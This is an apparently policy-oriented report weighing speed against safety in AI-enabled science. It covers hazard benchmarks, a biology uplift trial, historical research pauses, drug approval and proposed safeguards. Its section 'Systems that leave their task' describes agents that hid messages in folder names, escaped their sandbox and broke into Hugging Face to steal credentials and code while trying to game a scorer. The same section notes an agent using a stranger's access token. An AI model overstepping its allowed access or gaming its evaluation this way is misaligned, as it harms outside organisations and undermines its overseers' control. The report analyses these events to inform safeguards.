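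Mo's most alarming number is not very reliable. Mo calculates that the gap between what AI produces and what people can verify might grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. This assumes that the length of task an agent can complete will keep doubling every four to seven months, while people's capacity to check stays the same. But a longer task doesn't necessarily produce more claims to check, and people can check more with better tools. Mo replies that an AI checker also needs checking. That is fair, though a proof checker such as Lean is much easier to trust than a chatbot.

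Mo wants to change how scientists verify results without slowing the adoption of AI. So someone can take false results very seriously and still reject a general slowdown.

### Laboratory accidents

A reviewer can catch a mistake in a manuscript, but in an autonomous laboratory, software may send the same mistake straight to a robot. The model might propose heating a sealed vessel or mixing two chemicals that react violently, with no chemist nearby to object. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of hazard recognition for AI systems that use images, adds that laboratory hazards are often hard to see, since glassware is transparent, and that their consequences usually can't be undone.

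The best-known test of what models understand about these dangers is LabSafety Bench, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, from which the researchers wrote 3,128 open-ended tasks that ask a model to identify the hazards in an experiment or predict what would happen if someone did a step wrongly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered about 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but none of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. This gap is worrying because a model used in a real experiment would have to identify hazards without a list of possible answers.

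A miss rate of 30% matters more as a laboratory gets faster. Suppose that one experiment in 100 carries a serious hazard. A laboratory that runs 20 experiments a week will encounter about ten such hazards a year, and a model that misses 30% of them will overlook about three. An autonomous laboratory that runs 500 a week will encounter about 260, and the same model will overlook about 78. The risk per experiment is the same, but the faster laboratory depends much more on any other safeguards it has. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for safer autonomous laboratories, uses the LabSafety Bench results to argue for limits that the model cannot override.

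*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a much wider range of dangers. Nearly all of them did well on older concerns such as hate speech and privacy, and noticeably worse on safety in science. This is not surprising, since developers have had years to train models on the older concerns. But the benchmark's science category combines laboratory accidents with ethics and the spread of dangerous knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about accidents than LabSafety Bench.

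The danger may well be smaller than these scores suggest. The tests measure what models write, while a real laboratory has fume hoods, pressure valves and a limited stock of chemicals. People are not very good at the task either. GPT-4o outscored the human participants in an early version of LabSafety Bench. Robots also keep people away from the hazard. If a machine had drawn up the liquid that burned Sheri Sangji, there might have been a fire, but probably no one would have died.

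There also seems to be no published case of an AI-directed experiment seriously injuring someone. This is mildly reassuring, but few autonomous laboratories exist, most are only a few years old, and laboratories don't always publicise their accidents. People will learn more about the real injury rate as programmes like Genesis build more of these laboratories.

### Misuse in biology

Some biology research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used to help or to harm. Scientists who learn how a virus spreads can design a better vaccine, but someone else might use the same knowledge to cause an outbreak. That person would need knowledge, practical skill, materials and a place to work. Most of the concern about language models is that they could supply the knowledge and help a beginner learn the skill.

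#### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

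Three of the tasks formed the core of the procedure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is consistent with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gave no help.

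Success on individual tasks is a more sensitive measure. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. They estimated an 86% or so probability that AI helps at least somewhat. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the team monitored, and those who learned to grow cells did so about six days sooner.

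Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. On one core task, the models often gave wrong answers, and a beginner had no way to tell that they were wrong.

The trial probably overstates the danger in one respect, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find. It may understate the danger in other respects, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, particularly once people can connect a model to tools that automate laboratory work. If a lack of manual skill stopped most of the novices, an autonomous laboratory that accepted orders from anyone would remove that obstacle.

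#### What a developer says about experts

In June 2026 Anthropic made a more worrying statement in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

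This doesn't contradict the trial, because the two concern different people. A government programme or a rich organisation can hire trained staff with the practical skills, and may lack one piece of expertise that a model could provide. Hong and colleagues also suggest that experts get more out of AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. So the trial provides the least evidence about the people Anthropic is most worried about.

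Anthropic is judging its own product in this statement, and it does not quantify "significantly". The admission is more credible because the company has a commercial reason to play down the danger, though sceptics would answer that it also gains by making its models sound powerful. An independent trial with experienced scientists would be better evidence, but it would be hard to run safely or publish in full.

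In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. This gives some support to people who think the risk is exaggerated, since biological weapons are evidently hard to make even for a well-resourced group. But the cult failed partly because of technical mistakes that a patient expert adviser might have pointed out.

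Tong and colleagues also found that, in scientific settings, ordinary-looking questions sometimes led models to reveal restricted knowledge, and that several models became less safe when a harmful request was presented as academic enquiry. A model that refuses every sensitive biology question is of little use to a vaccine researcher, so a programme seeking quick results has a reason to loosen the filters. Those filters are meant to prevent a kind of harm in which one successful attempt could kill a very large number of people.

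### Systems that leave their task

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden text. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. The agents could still install software through a shared internal service.

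OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned a service into a message board by hiding notes in folder names, then used flaws in the service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code.

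Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without using the intended flaw. In their logs, they reasoned that the scorer would disqualify this, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check whether they had used the intended flaw.

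A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent may not have been malicious, but METR later found that agents joined the attack even though their own reasoning had identified it as outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and went on, "Yet goal solution." An instruction gives less protection than its author probably expected if a system can recognise it and still disregard it.

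Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The leaders who responded to another alert on 5 July did not realise that the message board existed. At OpenAI, the people who had the information were not the people who had the authority to stop the work.

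#### What this means for laboratories

The case is a poor model for ordinary research. It involved no robot or laboratory, and OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that its customers' systems have. OpenAI says those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. The model behind most of the attack was a prototype the company never meant to release. Someone could fairly conclude that a chemistry assistant is very unlikely to do anything similar.

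Events before the attack weaken this defence. On 12 May, during a training run unrelated to hacking, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, another agent that needed the same file used a stranger's exposed access token to look for it on Hugging Face. The agents were already bypassing the controls over a small data problem of the sort that biologists meet every week.

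The agents that Yang and colleagues tested also had impossible tasks, and they invented data. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems. In both cases the agents kept pursuing a goal they could not reach honestly. Such goals are common in research, because scientists often don't know whether a question has an answer. An AI scientist that could order supplies or book an instrument might look for a way round a refusal, and a platform that connects many agents to shared data and robots would give it more ways to try. This is a guess, since nobody has reported such behaviour in a laboratory, but the evidence for it is stronger than it was before July.

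METR's account has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to use unreliable AI agents to read much of the material, and agreed that the company could remove non-public information. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free model use. Their report and OpenAI's agree on the main facts.

### Ranking the harms

The table ranks the four harms from 1 (highest) to 4 on strength of evidence, severity, and difficulty of reversal. Severity means the worst outcome that seems realistic in a research programme. The rankings are judgements, and the middle ranks are close.

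| Harm | Evidence | Severity | Difficulty of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False results | 1: several tests on many models | 4: usually wasted work, sometimes injury | 4: others can correct the record, often after years |
| Systems leaving their task | 2: one large, well-documented incident | 2: theft so far, worse if agents control equipment | 3: owners can change passwords but can't recall copied data |
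| Laboratory accidents | 3: written tests, no published injury | 3: death or injury, usually of a few people | 2: permanent for the people hurt |
| Misuse in biology | 4: one inconclusive trial and a developer's judgement | 1: possibly an epidemic | 1: nobody can recall a virus that is spreading |

Of these harms, false results have the strongest evidence but are the least severe, while misuse in biology is the most severe but has the weakest evidence. An official who required strong evidence before funding a safeguard would therefore protect people from bad papers but not from an epidemic. Strong evidence that AI helps people cause outbreaks might well be an actual outbreak, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for that risk than for harms that scientists can correct later.

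The ranking also depends on the project. A team designing magnets faces a risk of false results and, if it uses robots, of accidents, but little risk of biological misuse. Most of the Genesis grants probably fund work closer to magnet design than to virology. The third premise of the charge is true of some safeguards in nearly every project, but the safeguards that might prevent a catastrophe matter in only a few projects.

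## Whether safeguards slow research down

The fourth premise of the charge is that people could keep safeguards against epidemics and serious accidents without slowing research too much. Defenders of speed can object that even these safeguards take too long. Some safeguards have delayed research for years and others have caused no delay, so the premise needs to be tested case by case.

### What counts as a trade-off

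A programme faces a trade-off between speed and safety if it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. Many programmes that seem to face a trade-off don't. In this invented example, an autonomous laboratory can review its experiments in one of three ways:

| Review | Experiments a week | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4 |
| A committee approves every experiment | 60 | 1 |
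| Software flags risky experiments, and the committee approves only those | 95 | 1 |

If every experiment currently needs the committee's approval, the laboratory can switch to flagging and run 35 more experiments a week without more accidents. After that, it faces a trade-off, because abolishing the committee would allow five more experiments a week but cause three more accidents a year. Critics are therefore right that the committee slows the laboratory down, but abolishing it would get people hurt.

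The laboratory can pay for the flagging software instead of giving up speed or responsibility. People who say a safeguard slows research often mean that it does so if the budget stays the same.

The time a check takes can also differ from the time it adds. If a robot takes eight weeks to arrive and its safety review takes five, a laboratory that starts the review on the day it orders the robot loses nothing. One that waits for delivery loses five weeks. Safeguards can therefore affect the timetable in three ways:

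- They can add waiting time, as a moratorium does, because the work cannot continue until they end.
- They can run in parallel with the research. The Human Genome Project set aside up to 5% of its budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of its work, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, and biologists went on sequencing in the meantime.
- They can save time later by preventing mistakes that take longer to put right, such as those in the rushed protein structures that Hill and Stein studied.

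Armstrong and colleagues' race model covers only the first possibility, since in it every gain in safety slows a team down.

### Operation Warp Speed

In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci reports that Moncef Slaoui, chief science adviser to Operation Warp Speed, said his team had worked out which parts of vaccine development it could speed up and which it shouldn't. The US government announced the programme on 15 May 2020, and the first Americans outside the trials were vaccinated on 14 December. Vaccines have usually taken more than ten years to develop.

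Moderna and government scientists settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Some of that speed came from earlier research.

Much of the rest came from spending money early. A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for mass production, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. Under Warp Speed, companies manufactured doses during the trials. Gary Disbrow, who ran the federal agency that funds medical emergency supplies, told BNN Bloomberg that waiting for final results would have delayed the start of manufacturing by six to eight months. The government spent more than $18 billion on development and advance orders, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. Early manufacturing put taxpayers' money at risk but did not make the vaccine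 less safe. Pfizer's chemists drew the same distinction about their COVID-19 pill in *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months*, where work done "at risk" meant a financial risk, not a risk to patients or workers.

The companies also overlapped their trials. Phase 1 tests a vaccine on a small group of healthy volunteers, phase 2 usually on dozens to hundreds of people, and phase 3 on thousands. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed and interviewed all six companies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that every company in phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1, though all six had first collected safety data from a small number of people. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 data and begin moving to phase 3, a step that might normally take six months. Companies ordinarily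 use such pauses to decide which products to fund, so much of the six months may not have been spent on scrutiny. GAO did not compare the quality of the faster review with that of a normal one.

Vaccine developers gained some of their speed by accepting greater safety risks. At least half of the companies began testing on people before they had finished certain animal studies, relying where they could on data from similar vaccines. According to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, the government institute running Moderna's first trial reportedly argued that the risk of delaying a vaccine was much greater than the risk of making healthy volunteers ill. Another company saved time by not finding the lowest effective dose, accepting that it might give people more than they needed.

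The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first two COVID-19 vaccines after a median of two months' follow-up, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. The FDA told the Government Accountability Office that most side effects appear within six weeks, so waiting another four months would probably have made the vaccines little safer. The wait would not have revealed the rare allergic reactions that doctors began to report, at about 11 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. A trial with some 20,000 vaccinated people is too small to find a reaction that rare, however long the trial lasts.

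The White House wanted to go faster and resisted the two-month requirement, which made authorisation before the November 2020 election all but impossible, but the FDA published it anyway. In March 2020, three academics had proposed speeding up testing by replacing phase 3 with a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes the appeal, which was the chance to save months of testing and thousands of lives. This would have been a real trade-off, because researchers would have endangered volunteers and learned less about side effects. The first COVID-19 challenge study, in Britain, did not infect anyone until March 2021.

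Most programmes couldn't copy all of this. A phase 3 vaccine trial ends once enough participants have caught the disease, which happened quickly during a pandemic but would take years for a rare infection. The more useful lesson for AI-enabled science is that a programme can often save time by spending more money before it has to compromise on safety.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that this might enable a common gut bacterium to make a toxin or cause cancer. On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* published a letter in which Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments until they could assess the risks. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,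 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

The voluntary halt had lasted seven months, but the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976 restricted research for much longer. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers. For some experiments, they also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not fully revise the rules until January 1979, and it lifted most of the restrictions in the early 1980s.

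The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that all this set research back by two or three years at most. He gives the estimate in his foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH at the time, without showing how he reached it. Walters thinks the rules' biggest fault was probably the lack of a clear process for revising them promptly, rather than their initial strictness. Without such a process, he argues, any proposal to relax the rules looked like a violation. If so, part of the delay added no safety, and the NIH could have avoided that part by setting a timetable for review.

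The disasters people feared from recombinant DNA never happened. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the worst fears greatly overstated. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. Walters answers that nobody had a firm basis for estimating the danger in 1974. That seems right, since officials have to choose safeguards using what they know at the time. But Fredrickson makes a more troubling criticism, that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Scientists could not do some of the experiments that would have shown the work to be safe. A pause should therefore allow research on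 the danger itself.

Berg argues that the scientists' caution won public trust and prevented restrictive laws, which would mean it saved time later. He organised much of the effort, so he is not a neutral judge. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes what came next as half a decade of recrimination, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to have courts ban the research. In his memoir, Fredrickson estimates that the subject took up at least half his working time from 1976 to 1978. Congress passed none of the proposed laws, possibly because of the guidelines, but the scientists' own warning may have started the fight.

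How much patients lost is equally uncertain. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale University warned that precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer, and that scientists should accept some risk. No product existed at the time. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, reached patients in 1982, and most of them could already use insulin from pigs or cattle. Berg also recalls that useful products took longer than expected because genes proved hard to manipulate. A two-year delay in the laboratory therefore did not necessarily delay treatment by two years.

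### The gain-of-function funding pause

A later pause in biology, on gain-of-function research, lasted more than five times as long as the first. Such research, as the term is used here, gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories that summer, the US government stopped new funding for this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, 38 months later.

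The pause initially stopped 21 projects. Some of the researchers were trying to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs in the animals. A three-year halt can also outlast a junior scientist's contract, and a laboratory that loses trained people can't restart as soon as its funding returns.

Officials eventually let ten of the 21 projects continue. If they had examined the projects before stopping them, those ten might have kept going with little or no loss of safety. For the other 11, there probably was a trade-off between speed and safety. The government used the pause to commission a study of the risks and benefits and to write a procedure for reviewing this kind of research. Nobody can tell whether the pause prevented an accident, because the chance of an accident in those 11 projects over three years was presumably small.

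The pause had no end date, and reviews under the new procedure took more time. Two influenza projects received approval only around the start of 2019, more than four years after the pause began. In 2012, influenza researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day halt that lasted a year. Berg's group, by contrast, had tied its halt to a conference that took place within months. Programmes that pause risky work could limit the delay by setting a date on which someone has to justify continuing the pause.

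### Drug approval

The classic example of a delay that prevented harm is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the application for more than a year while she asked for better safety data. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

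Critics of the FDA count the patients who die waiting for it to approve drugs. Their best-known example is beta blockers, heart drugs that British doctors were using years before American doctors could use most of them. When the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for heart attack survivors in November 1981, it expected the drug to save thousands of lives a year. The critics multiplied figures like this by the years of delay to estimate how many people had died. But the Norwegian trial that showed timolol's benefit most clearly had appeared only that April. Practolol, another beta blocker that critics had wanted in the 1970s, damaged some British patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it. Part of the delay was therefore the time it took to learn which drugs were safe and effective.

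Part of the delay in approving drugs came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the following decade. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000 years of life lost. As with Warp Speed, more money shortened the wait with a fairly small loss of safety.

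The same law also led to deadlines for reviewers, which may have done more harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, hiring reviewers had different effects from setting them deadlines, and a programme that wants quicker checks should prefer to hire.

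Nelson thinks approval is valuable because it gives a drug legitimacy, and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab provides some support for her view. The FDA approved it in June 2021 although the agency's outside advisers had not found the evidence convincing. Several large hospitals refused to offer it, Medicare limited payment to patients in trials, and its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. Early approval brought almost no benefit because so few people trusted the drug. Nicole Lurie, a former federal health official, had raised a similar concern about COVID-19 vaccines, telling ContagionLive that rushing authorisation could destroy confidence in vaccines generally and cause more deaths than it prevented. But careful testing doesn't guarantee trust, since many Americans refused vaccines that had been through large trials.

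The FDA now aims to review an ordinary drug application in about ten months and an urgent one in six, after a short initial check. The trials before that take years. Senators who want treatments to reach patients in weeks would therefore have to shorten the trials, either by finding a faster way to learn whether a drug works or by settling for knowing less about it.

### When a missing safeguard costs time

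AI companies lost time in August 2026 because they had lacked safeguards earlier. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of the trial-and-error training that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

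If a safety check takes three days and a pause takes 14, the check saves time on average when it lowers the chance of a pause by more than 3/14, or about 21 percentage points. That is hard to achieve with a routine check on a system that has shown no sign of trouble, but much easier after a warning like the one OpenAI had in May.

These pauses probably slowed research less than their length suggests, because both companies stopped only part of their work. The two rivals also paused at around the same time, so neither gave the other much chance to pull ahead. But a company can pause more than once. In September, OpenAI stopped further training and testing of its most capable models with tools after an agent bypassed its internet controls, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

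In an older example from medicine, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and it halted the other human trials at the university's gene therapy institute. It did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Gelsinger's death does not explain the whole delay, because gene therapy also had technical problems, including cases of leukaemia in a French trial. Prompt reporting would have taken the Pennsylvania team very little time.

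Some people inside the Genesis Mission accept this reasoning. Suresh Garimella, who chairs its advisory subcommittee, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that the mission should have security "designed in from the start rather than bolted on after a breach". In his article, *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he also asks Congress for at least $3 billion a year from 2028, but he does not say how much of it should pay for security.

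### A break-even rule

When a safeguard really does cost time, a simple rule can help to decide whether it is worth having. Three quantities matter: *B*, the yearly benefit of the research; *d*, the delay in years; and *H*, the size of the harm that the safeguard might prevent. The delay costs *B* × *d*. If the safeguard lowers the probability of the harm by *r*, it is worth *r* × *H* on average. The safeguard is therefore worth having if

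*r* > *Bd*/*H*.

With illustrative figures of $100 billion a year for *B*, 0.1 year (about five weeks) for *d*, and $5 trillion for *H*, the delay costs $10 billion. Dividing that by *H* gives a threshold of 0.2 percentage points. A safeguard that lowered the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.7% would pass, but one that lowered it only to 0.9% would not. A harm of $5 trillion is plausible for an epidemic. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, estimated more than three times as much for the United States alone.

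The threshold changes a good deal with the project and with how people run the safeguard:

| Invented case | Yearly benefit | Delay | Possible harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research, five-week review | $100 billion | 0.1 year | $5 trillion | 0.2% |
| The same review, mostly in parallel | $100 billion | 0.01 year | $5 trillion | 0.02% |
| The same research, three-year pause | $100 billion | 3 years | $5 trillion | 6% |
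| Magnet design, five-week review | $1 billion | 0.1 year | $50 million | 200% |

No safeguard can lower a probability by 200%, so the magnet designers should not wait five weeks for a review, though they might still want a check that takes an hour.

The rule applies to lives as well as dollars. In January 2021, about 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. If earlier vaccination prevented a tenth of deaths at that rate for four months, it saved roughly 36,000 people. A hidden side effect that killed one in 10,000 of 100 million recipients would have killed 10,000. By these rough figures, waiting for six months of follow-up would have caused more deaths than it prevented, even if the side effect definitely existed and the extra follow-up was certain to reveal it.

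The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can measure whether a safeguard lowers a risk by 0.3% or 0.1%. That uncertainty alone is not a reason to skip the safeguard. If two equally credible experts put the reduction at 1% and 0.02%, the average is 0.51%, well above the 0.2% threshold. But people can use the rule to justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough harm, since raising *H* a thousandfold lowers the threshold to 0.0002%. Estimates of the harm and of the benefit need equal scepticism.

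The rule also gives the same weight to reversible and permanent losses. Officials can drop a safeguard that proves unnecessary, and can use the delay to learn whether they need it, but they can't undo an epidemic. This is a reason to accept a safeguard that falls slightly short of the threshold. Delay still matters, because patients who die waiting for a treatment are a permanent loss too, and the recombinant DNA rules show that officials may be slow to drop safeguards they no longer need.

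Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't show who receives them. A company that expects to keep 20% of the benefit but pay for only 1% of the harm would weigh its own $2 billion loss from a delay against its own $50 billion loss from a disaster. A safeguard would be worthwhile for the company only if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 4 percentage points, which is 20 times the threshold for society as a whole. The company could therefore judge its own interests correctly and still reject a safeguard that is worthwhile for society.

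Finally, a rival may not wait. If there is a probability *q* that the delay lets a rival without the safeguard finish first, the world in that case gets the benefit on time and faces the original risk. The delay then costs nothing and the safeguard prevents nothing, but the country that waited suffers a loss, *L*, from coming second. The rule becomes

*r* > *Bd*/*H* + *qL*/((1 − *q*)*H*).

With *q* at 20% and *L* at $20 billion, the threshold in the virus example rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%. For research that everyone publishes, *L* may be close to zero, so a rival barely changes the threshold. If coming second were as bad as the disaster, as it might be with a decisive weapon, the threshold would be about 25%, and few safeguards could meet it unless the rival adopted them too. Even then, a country with a two-year lead would hardly increase *q* by waiting five weeks, so its threshold would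 stay close to 0.2%.

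## Safeguards that have been proposed, and how each works

Most of the safeguards proposed for AI-enabled science would delay a project by less than five weeks. An emergency stop on a robot causes no delay until somebody presses it, while one plan for AI development would delay the most powerful systems by about ten years. The proposals also address different harms, so a programme can't simply choose the quickest.

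### Limits on what an AI scientist can do

In *Risks of AI Scientists* (2025), Xiangru Tang of Yale University and colleagues argue that developers should put safeguarding ahead of autonomy. They sort the risks by the user's intent, the scientific field, and the work's possible effects outside the laboratory. Under their framework, institutions would train and license the people who use AI scientists, and developers would train the systems to recognise dangerous requests. The systems would also have to learn the effects of their actions, preferably in a simulation, before controlling real equipment. Other researchers have worked out parts of this framework in more detail.

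King proposes that a laboratory start by having a person approve every experiment an AI scientist plans, then relax this requirement as the system builds up a record of reliable work. Mo proposes something similar for agents that analyse data. The record may need to be longer than people expect. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one run in 100, a laboratory needs about 300 runs in a row without one. For fewer than one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. An autonomous laboratory that does 500 runs a week could reach the higher standard in six weeks, but one that does 20 a week would take almost three years.

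A system's good record with magnets is little evidence of how it will do with solvents, though, and an update to the model may make the old record useless. King therefore argues that oversight should also depend on how bad an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. A hazardous step would then need approval no matter how well the system had done before.

A laboratory can also restrict what the system can do. Jimenez and colleagues want explicit limits on what an agent may trigger, because agents have overstepped limits that existed only as instructions in ordinary language. A separate program could check each request against a list of permitted instruments, chemicals, quantities and websites, and refuse anything else. The check takes a fraction of a second, but a scientist who needs something that isn't on the list has to wait for someone to add it. King points out that several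 permitted steps can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a robot that is allowed to seal a vessel and to heat it could heat the vessel while it is sealed. The laboratory can catch some of these combinations by simulating the whole plan first.

King wants a person to approve hazardous or irreversible steps. This guards against accidents and misuse, but it can delay robots that work at night, when reviewers are usually off. If a reviewer is available for eight hours a day and requests arrive at all hours, the average request waits a little over five hours. The delay hardly matters if only one experiment in 20 needs approval and the robot can run the other 19 while it waits.

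It is less certain that people make good reviewers. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Losses were especially common in tasks that involved making a decision, as a sign-off does. Researchers may also lose the ability to judge an experiment if they never do one by hand. These are good reasons not to have people approve everything, but weaker reasons not to require approval for a few dangerous steps, where the aim is to prevent a rare disaster and a reviewer with three decisions a day can think about each one.

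If the reviewer misses something, the equipment may still prevent an accident. An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous state, such as a switch that cuts the power when a heater gets too hot. King says that interlocks and emergency stops must work independently of the AI, so that even a very capable system can't override them. These devices don't noticeably slow the work, and a purely mechanical one would still work if an intruder took over the laboratory's software. But a heater switch can't detect a new poison, and in general these devices protect only against dangers that an engineer foresaw and a sensor can detect.

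Somebody also needs the power to suspend the work. King proposes a responsibility map, which an institution would write before switching on a system. The map names who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors it, who can stop it, who checks the conclusions, and who investigates and reports a failure. Writing one might take a few days and could close part of the responsibility gap. A map might also have helped OpenAI to act on the warnings it had before the Hugging Face attack. But it doesn't make anyone use their power to stop the work when a deadline is close. A laboratory could make stopping easier by letting any technician do it and requiring a senior scientist to approve the restart.

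Mo wants research software to log every prompt, output and decision automatically, along with the reason for each step, so that investigators have records to work from. The log would also link each dataset to the conclusions that depend on it, so that the software can flag those conclusions when someone corrects the data. Such logs would have exposed many of the hidden failures that testers have found in AI-written research. Logging takes scientists little time, but Mo accepts that it needs storage and extra computing, and that it raises privacy problems when the data concern patients.

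The weakness is that an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Records of physical events are more trustworthy, especially when a second instrument confirms them. In King's example, a robot logs a transfer of 100 microlitres of liquid. The log proves only that the software sent the command, but a balance can show that the liquid arrived.

### Tools and materials for biology

These limits don't help if someone runs a dangerous tool in a laboratory of their own. Several proposals therefore concern what people can obtain.

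Under managed access, a developer gives powerful tools only to vetted users under stated conditions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, has designed such a scheme for biological AI tools. The developer first assesses how much harm a tool could do, and releases harmless ones openly. For a riskier tool, it keeps the model on its own computers, confirms who each user is, where they work and what they want it for, and logs what they do. A first application might take a few days, and later uses take no extra time.

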